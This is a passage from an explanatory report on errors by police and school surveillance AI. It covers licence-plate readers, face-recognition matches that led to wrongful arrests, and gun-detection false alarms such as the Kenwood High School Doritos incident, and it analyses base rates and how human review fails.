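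The reading seems to have been correct. Fox News' *Innocent woman says police use of Flock camera led to 13 days* (2026) reports that a camera about three miles west of the crash recorded her car heading east at 9:51 p.m., and the crash happened at around 9:53. Covering three miles in two minutes means averaging 90 miles per hour, which may have looked incriminating. But both times are given only to the minute, so the gap could be between just over one minute and just under three. Her average speed could then be anywhere from about 60 to 180 miles per hour, a range that includes much of the ordinary traffic on the interstate.

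Isaacs was asleep at home when police arrived. Police impounded her car even though she had a receipt showing where she had been and the car had no obvious collision damage. Guessing Headlights' *Florida Woman Wrongfully Jailed After FHP Identified Wrong Durango* describes the arrest affidavit, in which investigators reported marks "consistent" with damage to the Focus and smudges that someone appeared to have wiped away. They also cited witnesses, surveillance footage and the Flock data.

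Six months after the crash, police arrested Isaacs while she was trying to get her car back, according to *Flock Camera Error Led To Innocent Florida Woman's 13 Days In Jail* (2026). She faced eight felony charges, including three counts of vehicular homicide. *She was asleep at home* (Komando, 2026) reports that she faced a possible 145 years in prison. She spent 13 days in jail, including 86 hours in solitary confinement, aَccording to *Woman Spends 86 Hours In Solitary Confinement Due To Flock Cameras* (Woodard, 2026).

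Other evidence pointed to a different car. A witness had described a maroon vehicle and given a partial plate number that did not match hers, and there was maroon paint on the Focus, according to Reason's *Brickbat* (2026). Prosecutors dropped every charge after her lawyer presented an analysis of times and distances. Police then arrested another woman, who owned a maroon Durango. Investigators allege she had its driver-side doors replaced after the crash.

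In September 2026, Isaacs testified in the US Senate about how the Flock cameras had led the Florida Highway Patrol to arrest her (Charles, 2026, *Florida Woman Tells Congress She Spent 13 Days In Jail*).

The R Street Institute calls the failure human, not technological, and Reason argues that officers already had enough information to rule Isaacs out. The evidence mostly supports them, because the camera recorded the plate and location correctly, and people decided what that meant. But the search still determined whom police looked at. 404 Media reports that they searched for a black Durango. If they filtered by colour, the results would have left out any maroon Durango that the software had labelled correctly, making Isaacs look like a better match than she was.

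A search can also go wrong when police have no plate number. In San Diego in 2025, police were looking for a red Alfa Romeo after an attempted carjacking and had only a description. Flock's software found a different red Alfa Romeo, which had been five miles away at the time of the crime. Officers arrested all three people in it, and one of them spent nearly a month in jail.

### The wrong driver

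A plate identifies a car only while it stays on that car. Thieves sometimes take plates from an inconspicuous vehicle and put them on a stolen one. In two months of 2025, Los Angeles police recovered 24 stolen plates from cars that nobody had reported stolen. Criminals can also clone a plate by copying another car's number. The real owner still has both plates, so they may not know about the copy until the police or a fine arrives.

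Even when the plate is on the right car, the registered keeper may not be driving, and the camera may not have a usable picture of the driver. In Redmond, Washington, officers detained a suspect's innocent father after data in the Flock system linked him to the suspect's vehicle. A woman in Cumberland, Rhode Island, is suing the town because officers mistakenly arrested her after using a Flock photograph to identify the driver of a car they had been pursuing.

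### Cases without a rate

The Institute for Justice searched media reports and court records for errors and found at least 27 cases between 2018 and July 2026, most of them since 2023. In nearly two-thirds, officers noticed the mistake only after they had pointed guns at innocent people. Machine errors accounted for about a third of the mistakes. In the rest, officers had entered wrong information or misinterpreted the data.

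The list has since grown to 36 entries. Judging by their short descriptions, about 12 involve misread plates and 9 involve wrong or outdated hotlist records. The other 15 mostly involve officers who picked the wrong car or person or misunderstood an alert, though some descriptions are too vague to classify.

The same 36 entries appear in the Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026), which had 279 incidents in early December 2026. About 80 concern officers who tracked partners, rivals or relatives, and most of the others involve other deliberate misuse. The database covers only fixed plate readers, not cameras on police cars or speed, red-light and toll cameras.

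These counts do not measure how often plate readers cause wrongful stops. Calculating a rate requires the total number of alerts or stops, which the collection does not have, and many wrongful stops never appear in news reports or court records. Reporting also varies by place. Jarrett (2026) found in *Database Shows Abuse of License Plate Readers* that 57 of the 170 incidents then in the database were in Georgia, which has about 3 percent of the US population. Abuse may be more common in Georgia, or police and journalists there may look harder for it.

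The incidents on the list vary widely in size. One covers 1,427 alerts that police in Roseville, California, received over two years for cars supposedly stolen or used in a felony. Police there found that the cameras had misread the plate in 71 percent of the alerts, or about 1,000, according to TechSpot's *One California town found Flock's license plate cameras were wrong* (2026).

The headline of *Flock Cameras In This California Town* (Hughes, 2026) wrongly gives 29 percent as the share of plates that the cameras read correctly. The figure refers to alerts, not to all the plates the cameras read. Hughes contrasts it with Flock's own accuracy claims of 93 to 99 percent, but both figures can be correct. Suppose cameras read a million plates and get 98 percent right, leaving 20,000 misreads. If one in 2,000 of these happens to match a hotlist entry, there are 10 false alerts. If the cameras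 correctly flag only four listed cars, 10 of the 14 alerts, or 71 percent, are misreads.

The same reasoning applies to the Institute for Justice's calculation that 93 percent accuracy implies well over a billion inaccurate readings a month. The letter in *Chairman Hawley Investigates AI-Powered Flock Cameras Amidst Privacy Concerns* (2026), from Senator Hawley's office, also puts Flock's network at more than 20 billion scans a month, so the arithmetic is sound. However, a wrong reading causes an alert only if it matches an entry on a hotlist, and the vast majority of wrong readings do not.

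Three places have published figures that come closer to a rate, but each measures something different:

| Place | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Roseville, California | Alerts in which the camera misread the plate | 71% of 1,427 |
| Los Angeles | Plates that officers confirmed as correctly read, on cars that were not stolen | 161, compared with 5,911 different plates that set off alerts |
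| Oak Park, Illinois | Stops after a Flock alert that ended in release because of data problems | One-third or more in a typical period |

The Oak Park figure is the most useful for an innocent driver because it counts stops. It comes from the only regular report of its kind that the Institute for Justice could find.

The Los Angeles audit deals mainly with bad hotlist entries and gives no misread rate. Its 161 cases are 2.7 percent of the plates that set off alerts. Futurism, quoted in Slashdot's *How Accurate Are Flock's AI-Powered License-Reading Cameras?*, compared the 161 cases with 337 recoveries of stolen cars and calculated an "error rate" of 32.3 percent. That calculation leaves out every other outcome, including 4,575 alerts with no recorded action. The alerts came from Axon cameras inside police cars, not Flock cameras.

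Futurism and 404 Media say police pulled over all 161 drivers. The inspector general says only that officers confirmed the plates and that later investigation found the cars were not stolen. The true number of wrongful stops could be lower, or higher if officers left some out of the system. The software let officers record only one outcome per alert and filled in "no action taken" if they chose nothing. The inspector general warns that the data is neither complete nor accurate.

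### What confirming the plate would catch

Police and manufacturers generally reply that an alert is only a lead, which justifies further inquiry but not, by itself, a stop or an arrest. Flock says it trains officers to check that the plate in front of them is the one they are looking for. The Roseville Police Department says alerts are never "the sole justification" for a stop and that officers need independent grounds. Los Angeles has a weaker policy, which requires officers to "attempt to verify" an alert before stopping a car.

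How much this helps depends on the type of error:

| What went wrong | Does the car's plate match the alert? | Check that could reveal the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Misread character or state | No | Reading the whole plate, including the state |
| Wrong or stale hotlist entry | Yes | Asking the agency that made the entry |
| Car was only near the crime | Yes | Comparing damage, colour, timing and witness accounts |
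| Cloned or stolen plate | Yes | Comparing the car's make and colour with the register |
| Owner was not driving | Yes | Finding out who was at the wheel |

Confirming the plate catches misreads but few other errors. It would have prevented the stop in Sherwood, but made the case against Isaacs look stronger, because the plate was hers. When a hotlist entry gives only part of a plate, officers also have to compare the car's plate with the original crime report, because the listed characters do appear on the car.

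Officers appear to catch many misreads before stopping anyone. Misreads made up 71 percent of alerts in Roseville, but only about a third of the known cases in the Institute for Justice's national collection. The comparison is loose because the figures come from different places and sources, but the gap is what one would expect if officers discard most misreads. Officers cannot catch most of the remaining errors by checking the plate again.

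Checking a hotlist entry takes longer. In Los Angeles, the first alert does not tell officers why a plate is listed, so they have to look it up while following the car. The other agency's record may also be out of date. Replying to the audit, the police department blamed other jurisdictions and owners for delays in clearing plates from the lists. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, has blamed the FBI's national crime database, which he calls "archaic". Both explanations are plausible, but a driver cannot correct any of these databases during a stop. How much officers trust a machine's output is a separate problem that also affects face matches.

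### Fines without a stop

With an automated fine, no officer compares the plate with the car on the road. According to *Smartphone-Based Method for Automated Speed Enforcement* (Li, Malagavalli and colleagues, 2026), existing speed enforcement systems usually combine radar with plate reading at one spot, or time a car between two cameras that may be miles apart. Other cameras check through the windscreen for a phone in the driver's hand or an unfastened seat belt. In each case, the notice goes to the vehicle's registered owner, who is identified from the plate.

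Li and colleagues built a cheaper version that works with video from smartphones. It estimates how far a car has moved between two frames with this formula:

distance = (movement in the picture ÷ car's length in the picture) × 4.5 metres

The system calculates speed by multiplying the distance a vehicle moves between frames by 30 frames per second. It estimates that distance by assuming every vehicle is 4.5 metres long, the typical length of an American passenger car. A car only 3.6 metres long therefore appears to be going 25 percent faster than it is, so at 40 miles per hour it would be recorded at 50.

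In tests on recordings from Austin, Texas, the speed estimate was within 20 percent of the true value in 16.3 percent of cases. The correct plate was among the system's ten best guesses in 29.7 percent of cases. If the two results were independent, the system would meet both standards about 5 percent of the time. On a Brazilian set of 1,800 images, the software read 46 percent of plates correctly. This prototype is far from ready to issue fines, and its error rates are weak evidence about radar cameras already in use.

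Wrongful fines happen with established cameras. In 2021, a man in Surrey, England, received a fine for driving in a bus lane in Bath, where he had not been. The mistake was obvious from the photograph, which showed a pedestrian in a top with the word KNITTER on it. The system had read the word as the man's plate, KN19 TER.

The photograph is usually the best place for an owner to start when contesting a fine, since it may show a misread character or a different make of car. If someone has copied the plate onto a similar-looking car, the mistake is harder to prove, and the owner may need a receipt or other evidence that the real car was elsewhere.

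If someone else was driving, the outcome depends on local law. In Britain, the Road Traffic Act 1988 requires the keeper to tell the police who was driving if they ask, and the driver then faces the penalty for speeding. In New York City, the owner is liable for a speed camera fine even if someone else was driving with permission, but the fine adds no points to anyone's licence. An owner who had reported the car stolen before the offence has a defence.

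## Face matches, human checks and wrongful arrests

To guard against false matches, police departments that use face recognition usually have a rule that a match is only a lead and that a person decides what to do about it. Jacksonville Beach, Florida, put this rule in writing in 2022. According to a lawsuit, the police in Florence, Kentucky, have the same rule. In both places, a face match still led police to arrest the wrong man.

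The rule protects people only if several things are true:

- The reviewer can tell a true match from a lookalike.
- The software's answer does not sway the reviewer.
- Somebody looks for evidence that does not depend on the match.
- Anyone who doubts the match is free to reject it.

Nearly all the known wrongful arrests began with police comparing a picture from a crime scene, after the event, with a database of mugshots or driving licence photographs. When police use face recognition live, an officer can walk up to the person and ask who they are.

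### Somebody always ranks first

In a search after the event, an operator enters a picture of an unknown person (the probe image). The software returns the faces with the highest similarity scores, sometimes dozens or even hundreds. At most one of these people is the person in the picture, as the *First Amended Complaint* (2026) points out in a lawsuit that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) backs against police in Florida. If that person is not in the database, every candidate is wrong, even the one ranked first.

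Florida's shared database, FACES, held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. If its software made false matches at the same rate as the NEC software in the British street test, about one in 59 million comparisons, a search for someone not in the database would produce about 0.65 false matches on average (38.5 ÷ 59). The chance of at least one false match would be about 48 percent, compared with about 1 in 6,000 for a watchlist of 10,000 faces. The Florida figure is rough because FACES uses different software and some people probably appear in it more than once.

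A larger database also tends to produce a closer lookalike. The most similar of 1,000 strangers may share the suspect's age and hairline, while the most similar of 38 million may share nearly every feature visible in a blurred picture. The reviewer therefore has to tell the suspect apart from one of the strangers in the database who look most like him.

### Comparing two strangers

People recognise friends even in bad photographs, which may lead them to overestimate how well they can compare strangers' faces. In *The Glasgow Face Matching Test* (2010), Burton, White and McNeill showed people pairs of clear, frontal photographs taken with two different cameras and asked whether each pair showed one person or two. The average score on the 40-pair version was about 81 percent, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

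White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested a task closer to police work in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*. They gave participants lists of candidates that a real system had selected from a passport database. With adult faces, participants made errors more than half the time. Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better than students, so practice alone seems to help little. Specially trained facial examiners did 20 percentage points better. This is consistent with the average error rate of about 30 percent that the ACLU lawyers cite for professional examiners on simulated searches.

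A reviewer with that error rate still helps, but much less than the rule assumes. Suppose the top candidate is the right person in half of all searches, and the reviewer accepts 70 percent of true matches and 30 percent of lookalikes. Out of 100 searches, the reviewer accepts 35 true matches and 15 false ones. Review therefore raises the share of correct matches from 50 to 70 percent, but three in ten accepted matches are still the wrong person.

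Police may have more time than participants in an experiment, and they can ask a colleague for a second opinion, but their pictures may be much worse. The software has improved since 2015, which helps when the right person is in the database, but when that person is missing, a better algorithm may find a more convincing lookalike.

### A 93 percent match

Reviewers normally see the software's answer before they form their own opinion. In *Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces were. Some volunteers saw only the faces, while others also saw an earlier decision about whether the two were the same person. Seeing this decision shifted the ratings by a full step on the scale, and it made no difference whether volunteers believed it came from a computer or a human.

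The labels changed how much similarity volunteers required before calling a pair a match, but did not make them worse overall at distinguishing true matches from false ones. A reviewer who has just seen the word "match" will therefore accept more true matches, but also more lookalikes. Fysh and Bindemann (2018) found in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* that people judged pairs less accurately when the label was wrong, which is the only time the human check can correct the machine.

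A percentage can be even more persuasive than a label. Shortly before midnight on November 2, 2023, a man in a Jacksonville Beach McDonald's repeatedly asked a young girl to leave with him. Police circulated pictures of him, and on December 15 a patrol officer at the sheriff's office in neighbouring Jacksonville emailed back a result that included "Similarity: 93%". The result pointed to Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers. *A 93% AI Facial Recognition Match Helped Get Him Arrested* (Torpey, 2026) reports that the officer called it a match and did not add that it was only a lead.

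Torpey's account relies mostly on a new version of the complaint, which Dillon's lawyers asked the court to accept in late November 2026. The city opposes the request, and no court has yet tested the allegations.

The 93 percent is a similarity score, like City Sentinel's 0.35, not a probability. The officer leading the investigation apparently did not ask how many candidates the search had returned or how they had scored.

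The officer called Dillon the same afternoon. Dillon said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, apart from passing the exit on the highway, and described a scar running from his hairline to his nose. By Dillon's account, the officer replied, "I'm convinced it's you." A scar like that might not have been visible in the pictures, which showed the suspect's face at an angle and partly in shadow. But the officer had the original video and could have checked it for a scar.

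Three days later, a crime analyst at the sheriff's office reported that he had run the picture through several face recognition programs "with negative results". According to Dillon's lawyers, nobody there compared the two findings or told the Jacksonville Beach police about the negative results. If those programs searched a database that included Dillon, the negative results were a good reason to doubt the match.

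### Evidence that pointed elsewhere

The restaurant's manager had told police that the suspect was a "regular customer" whom she had seen several times, but Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. Her statement also suggested that older recordings might contain better pictures of the suspect. The suspect had apparently ordered online or through an app, so the restaurant chain might have had his phone number, email address or payment details. Dillon's lawyers believe that police never asked for any of this.

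Police also had better pictures than the ones they used in the face search, which an officer had taken by photographing the restaurant's computer screen with his phone. A detective sergeant in Gainesville offered to help identify the man if he could have a picture that was not a photograph of a screen, but he never received one.

The investigator did request plate reader data for Dillon's truck and motorcycle over three days around the incident, and cameras in the county had recorded neither. On its own, this is fairly weak evidence of innocence, because plate readers miss vehicles and Dillon could have travelled in someone else's. But combined with the distance and the manager's description of a regular customer, it should have prompted more questions.

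In July 2024, after six months with no entries in the case file, the investigator asked for an arrest warrant. His application included the 93 percent match but not the plate reader results, the distance, the words "regular customer" or the telephone call. A deputy arrested Dillon at home in August. He spent a night in jail and had to pledge the title to his truck to get out. Prosecutors dropped the charges in October.

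The officer had looked for independent evidence, found some and left it out. Requiring officers only to investigate further would not have prevented this. The Jacksonville Beach policy calls matches "strictly investigative leads" but, according to the ACLU lawyers, gives no guidance on what evidence officers need before requesting a warrant.

Drawing on a Washington Post investigation, Guariglia (2025) writes in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* that officers routinely skip their own investigation and arrest the top match. He works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that wants to ban police use of face recognition. Known wrongful arrests cannot show how common the practice is, because there is usually no lawsuit or news story when an officer checks a match and rejects it.

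### A lineup that repeats the error

A witness who picks the suspect out of a photo lineup may do little to confirm a face match. The lineup shows the suspect among fillers, people whom police know to be innocent. The software chose the suspect because he resembles the person in the crime-scene picture, and police then chose the fillers because they resemble the suspect. An innocent suspect may therefore look more like the culprit than anyone else in the lineup.

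The value of a lineup depends on how much more often witnesses pick guilty suspects than innocent ones. Bayes' rule can express this in odds:

odds after = odds before × P(picked | guilty) / P(picked | innocent)

Suppose a suspect has a 50 percent chance of being guilty before the lineup, and witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60 percent of the time. If they pick an ordinary innocent suspect 10 percent of the time, a guilty suspect is 6 times as likely to be picked as an innocent one, and a pick raises the probability of guilt to 86 percent. If they pick an innocent lookalike from a face search 40 percent of the time, a guilty suspect is only 1.5 times as likely to be picked, and a pick raises the probability to 60 percent. These percentages are invented, but a pick is always weaker evidence of guilt when the innocent suspect is a lookalike.

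In Dillon's case, police showed the lineup only to the restaurant manager, who had been busy and had not followed the man's conversation with the girl. The manager saw six photographs one at a time and then all together, which let her compare them. She picked Dillon and wrote that she was "100% percent sure". Police never showed the girl any photographs. She had described a man in his sixties, but the five other people in the lineup were roughly 44 to 54 years old.

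The Jacksonville sheriff's office had a stronger lineup in the case of Jalil Richardson, of Charlotte, North Carolina. He spent nearly three months in jail over a car theft, according to Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him*. The software had given an 85 percent match between his photograph and surveillance footage. The victim and the victim's brother, who had both spent about half an hour with the real suspect, then each picked Richardson from a lineup. Prosecutors told Action News Jax that the match and the two identifications were enough for probable cause, the level of evidence American police need for an arrest.

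The sheriff's office denies that the software decided the case, pointing to the two witnesses and to a judge who agreed that there was probable cause. This is a reasonable defence of the officers, who had more than a match percentage to go on. But neither identification was independent of the search, because both witnesses were looking at a man whom the software had selected for his resemblance to the suspect. Richardson's timesheets, which were independent of the match, showed that he had been at work in North Carolina. Prosecutors dropped the case after his lawyer supplied the timesheets.

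In more than half of the 15 wrongful arrests that ACLU lawyers had counted by July 2026, a witness had picked the wrongly matched person from a lineup. In other cases, an officer confirmed the match by eye. Police in New Jersey arrested Nijeer Parks this way in 2019, although he had been miles from the crime and had an alibi they could have checked. He spent ten days in jail.

A lineup can also make it harder for the arrested person to sue. In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after a face search led to a lineup and a carjacking victim picked her from it. She spent 10 hours in jail. Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025) reports that the judge found the arrest troubling but dismissed the suit because Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause.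 The officer had not been immediately aware of evidence that would have cleared her. If courts mainly consider what an officer knew, officers who look for less evidence may be better protected from lawsuits.

Detroit police have since changed their rules and no longer make arrests based only on face recognition results or on lineups that come from a face search, according to Michigan Public (2025).

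### Who can still reject the match

Before an arrest, a match may pass from an analyst to an investigator, a prosecutor, a judge and the officers who carry out the warrant. Any of them could in principle stop the arrest, but each sees less of the original evidence than the one before and may assume that somebody else has checked it.

After Dillon's arrest, Jacksonville Beach police said that the prosecutor's office decides whether a warrant request goes forward. The Pinellas County sheriff's office, which runs FACES, blamed the users. It says in Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest* that face recognition alone can never provide probable cause and that its agreement with Jacksonville Beach required officers to be trained first. Even if both statements are accurate, the safeguards they describe did not keep Dillon out of jail.

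The officers who make the arrest usually know the least about the match. In July 2025, US Marshals in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps on a warrant obtained by police in Fargo, North Dakota, according to ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*. Lipps spent months in jail over a bank fraud there that she had not committed. The marshals could check that she was the person named in the warrant, but not whether she was the woman Fargo police were looking for.

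A judge can reject a face match only if the warrant application explains how police arrived at the name. In November 2026, S. Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, ruled on this problem in Alain Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit against a Florence detective for false arrest and malicious prosecution. A face match had led to Osorio's arrest for check fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank when somebody presented the check.

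Meredith held that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports. He also saw "good reason" to believe that the warrant would not have been issued if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio. At this stage, Meredith denied the detective qualified immunity, which protects American officials from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right.

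The ruling lets the case continue but does not decide who wins. The detective denies wrongdoing, and a judge deciding whether to dismiss a suit generally has to assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true. The word "uncorroborated" also limits the ruling, which would help someone police arrested on a match alone, but perhaps not Woodruff or Richardson, whose arrests also rested on witnesses.

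Police can lose evidence by relying on a face match, even when the match may be right. In Cleveland, Ohio, they obtained a warrant to search the home of Qeyeon Tolbert, a murder suspect, without telling the judge that they had relied on face recognition, according to the ACLU of Ohio. They found evidence there and charged him. Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case* reports that the trial judge later threw out that evidence and compared the match to a tip from an anonymous informant. Prosecutors appealed. The comparison is apt because an anonymous tip may also be correct, but police still have to confirm it before they can search someone's home.

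### When the person is there to ask

Live face recognition in London has a much better record on arrests. The BBC reports that the Metropolitan Police's cameras falsely flagged ten people in the year to September 2025. Officers stopped six of them, spoke to each for less than five minutes, and arrested none.

The difference lies partly in the question that the officer has to answer:

| | Live alert | Search after the event |
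|---|---|---|
| Question | Is this the person on the watchlist? | Was this person at the scene of the crime? |
| What the reviewer compares | A photograph with a person | Two pictures, one of them often poor |
| What can settle it | A name, an identity document, a visible scar | An alibi, payment records, phone location, other footage |
| How long the known mistakes lasted | Under five minutes for the six London stops | Hours to months in jail |

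Someone who resembles a person on a watchlist can clear themselves with an identity document. That would not have helped Dillon, because police already knew who he was. They were wrong about where he had been nine months before his arrest, and he could only prove this with records or witnesses. A search after the event also gives the investigator time to build a case against the wrong person, whereas officers usually begin a street stop by asking a question.

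Talking to the person may matter more than looking at them. Officers stopped six of the ten, so in most cases looking at the face was not enough to settle the person's identity. The BBC does not explain why they left the other four alone, and some may have disappeared into the crowd. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), passport officers compared photographs with people in front of them and accepted 14 percent of the photographs that showed somebody else.

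Ten cases are also too few to establish that live checks are safe. With zero arrests in ten cases, the same kind of confidence interval as before shows that the true arrest rate could be as high as about 31 percent. Having few false alerts is good for the public, but it may make officers less watchful for mistakes. If about 199 of every 200 alerts are correct, an officer has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

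Officers normally respond to an alert by talking to the person first, which gives some protection against wrongful arrest. Some people are on the watchlists because they have to obey court conditions, and officers may only need to check that they are doing so. The force reported 962 arrests from 2,077 alerts, so more than half led to no arrest.

Even a short stop can be unpleasant. After a London camera wrongly identified Shaun Thompson in February 2024, he told the BBC that the officers who stopped him had been "intimidating" and "aggressive".

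In September 2023, a casino's facial recognition system in Reno, Nevada, flagged Jason Killinger, who was gambling there, as a "100 percent match" for another man. Futurism reports that a police officer arrested him and that he spent 12 hours under arrest. The officer could question Killinger face to face, as officers do in London, but trusted the software instead.

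## False, missed and late danger alerts

A camera system that detects guns, fires or fights can send armed police to the wrong person even if it doesn't identify anyone. Much of the harm comes from how people respond to its alerts.

A false alarm is an alert about a danger that isn't there, as when the system mistakes a packet of crisps for a gun or steam for smoke. A missed danger is a real gun, fire or fight that never sets off an alarm. A late alarm is correct but arrives too late for people to use it.

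### What it costs to find one more gun

For guns, as for faces, a lower threshold means fewer misses but more false alarms. Suppose that over several years, the cameras in a large school district film people holding 10 million harmless objects and 10 guns. The error rates in this table are invented:

| Threshold | Guns detected | Harmless objects flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that show a gun |
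|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6 of 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 5.7% |
| Medium | 8 of 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.8% |
| Low | 9 of 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.09% |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium finds two more guns and adds 900 false alarms, or 450 per extra gun found. Lowering it again to low finds one more gun and adds 9,000 false alarms. Nearly all the extra alarms are false because guns are rare.

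Whether 450 false alarms are acceptable depends on the response to each one. Someone in an office could check all 450 pictures in two and a half hours, at 20 seconds each. But 450 is far too many if each false alarm sends officers with drawn guns to a school.

Dumitru and Spînu measured this trade-off for fire and smoke. On 4,306 still pictures, their detector alone raised an alarm for 89.7 percent of those with fire or smoke and 19.4 percent of those without. Adding filters for confidence, size and colour cut the false alarm rate to 8.9 percent but also cut the detection rate to 53.6 percent.

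The filters worked much better on video, where the system also waited for a fire to persist over several frames. False alarms fell from 13 of 25 harmless clips to 1, and the system missed only 1 of 24 fires, probably because the filters had many frames in which to accept a real fire. With only 25 harmless clips, the actual rate of false alarms could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 20 percent. An operator also can't work out from a rate per clip how many alarms to expect in a day.

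One weapon detector found 90.2 percent of the weapons in its test pictures, and 94.3 percent of its detections were correct. However, about 80 percent of those pictures contained a weapon, so a much smaller share of its detections would be correct on a school camera, where weapons are much rarer. The training pictures included phones, wallets, banknotes and cards as examples of harmless objects, but pupils carry many other things.

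### The alarm at Kenwood High School

Schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, use a gun detector from Omnilert, which analyses video from their existing cameras. On October 20, 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating Doritos outside Kenwood High School while he and three friends waited for a ride home from football practice. The software flagged him as possibly holding a gun. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports that the software gave a probability of 90 percent, according to a lawsuit, and that Omnilert's monitoring staff reviewed the alert and passed it on.

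Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the sequence:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issued the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police representative reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours |
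| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The reviewers therefore rejected the alert about 17 minutes before police arrived, but the principal didn't know. According to the Baltimore Banner's account of findings by Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education, the principal had opened a link in a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. Doing this on a phone can make a user miss a text message cancelling the alert. The principal noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the school grounds.

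Under the school system's rules, principals receive alerts for information only, and the safety office decides whether to call the police. Cancelling the alert in Omnilert did not stop the principal from reporting it by another route. The message also changed before it reached the officers, who were responding to a report of an armed person even though three people had rejected the picture that the machine had flagged.

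According to the complaint, at least six police cars pulled up and eight officers ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn (Simpson, 2026, *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*). The officers handcuffed and searched all four boys and found no weapons. One officer thanked the boys for not running away, which he said "would have been a real problem". The police department defended its response, although WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* reports that body-camera footage shows officers doubting the alert.

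The inspector general's office attributed the false alarm mainly to the position and angle of Allen's hand. It also found that the system "did not show any bias", because the software analyzes moving objects and does not use race or gender. That reasoning is incomplete, because face recognition makes more errors for some groups without using race as an input, and other software can too. Checking for such a difference would require comparing false alarms across groups of pupils. Allen's grandfather asked whether the principal would have called the police if the boys had been white, which is a question about people rather than the detector.

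Omnilert says its system worked as designed, and Government Technology reports that the school superintendent defended its use. The review did catch the mistake within two minutes, which partly supports them. But the inspector general found that school procedures allowed staff to pass cancelled alerts to police as active threats. Fifteen people had received the alert, and each had to notice that it was over. The school system said it had trained its administrators but supplied no attendance records to prove this. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts and having staff use Omnilert's app instead of relying on text messages.

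The four students sued in November 2026. Griffith (2026), in *Students sue Baltimore County schools*, quotes their claim that officials used the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". This seems overstated, since the schools had a review procedure and the reviewers followed it. According to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert Litigation*, the students want a court to bar the county from using such systems until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff.

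The lawsuit also alleges that more than 99 percent of the county's alerts were false positives. According to the inspector general's figures, Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96 percent of the objects that the software flagged. Of the alerts that went on to the schools between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1 percent required a call to the police. These figures imply that fewer than 1 in 2,500 of the original flags needed police. Matthews points out that the others were not all mistakes, because some showed replica weapons or objects worth checking.

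### The case for an earlier warning

Omnilert argues that spotting a gun before anyone fires it gives a school more time to react. Even a minute could let teachers lock their doors. Most false alarms do little harm if staff can dismiss them quickly. There is some evidence that detectors find real guns. Carder (2026), in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*, reports that an AI detection system in one district identified six. A Baltimore County councilman said that officials had shown him cases in which Omnilert helped prevent "bad outcomes", but he did not describe any.

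Six detections show that the technology can work, but not how many guns it missed or whether anyone would have fired the ones it found.

In January 2025, a 17-year-old shot and killed a 16-year-old student, Josselin Corea Escalante, at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, which had Omnilert's gun detection system. A student injured in the attack sued the company in May 2026. The complaint alleges that the system was running but did not identify the handgun before the shooting began, and that Omnilert had not adequately disclosed how lighting, distance, camera placement and visibility limit the system. No court has established these allegations.

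The Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025) notes that video detection cannot find a gun that the camera cannot see. If half of all attackers kept their guns out of view until they fired, a detector that found 90 percent of visible guns could give advance warning of at most 45 percent of attacks.

People also take time to respond to an alarm. At Kenwood, the review took up to two minutes, and the first officer arrived six minutes after the principal's report. At that pace, police would reach a real gunman about eight minutes after the camera detected the gun. The warning would probably help more by starting a lockdown, but only if the school locked down before the review was complete, and locking down that early would make false alarms more disruptive.

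Four of Maryland's 24 school districts used AI video detection in 2025, and six were considering it. Cost is part of the appeal. Districts reported paying about $3,000 per school to install it, plus $100 to $300 per camera each year, compared with about $100,000 for one AI walk-through detector.

Seven districts told the center that weapon detection had made schools safer, and some described a "huge deterrent effect". Their answers covered metal detectors as well as cameras, and districts that have bought a system may be inclined to judge it favourably. The center found no definitive research showing that these systems reduce incidents. It cites national studies that found no consistent reduction in threats, fights or victimisation, but those studies were about metal detectors and are too old to establish whether AI cameras work.

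Public, independent tests of commercial gun detectors, comparable to the British tests of police face recognition, are hard to find. Without them, a school has to rely largely on the vendor's account of how many guns its product misses. The center planned to gather formal evaluations for a final report due by December 1, 2026.

### Why crowds make alarms late

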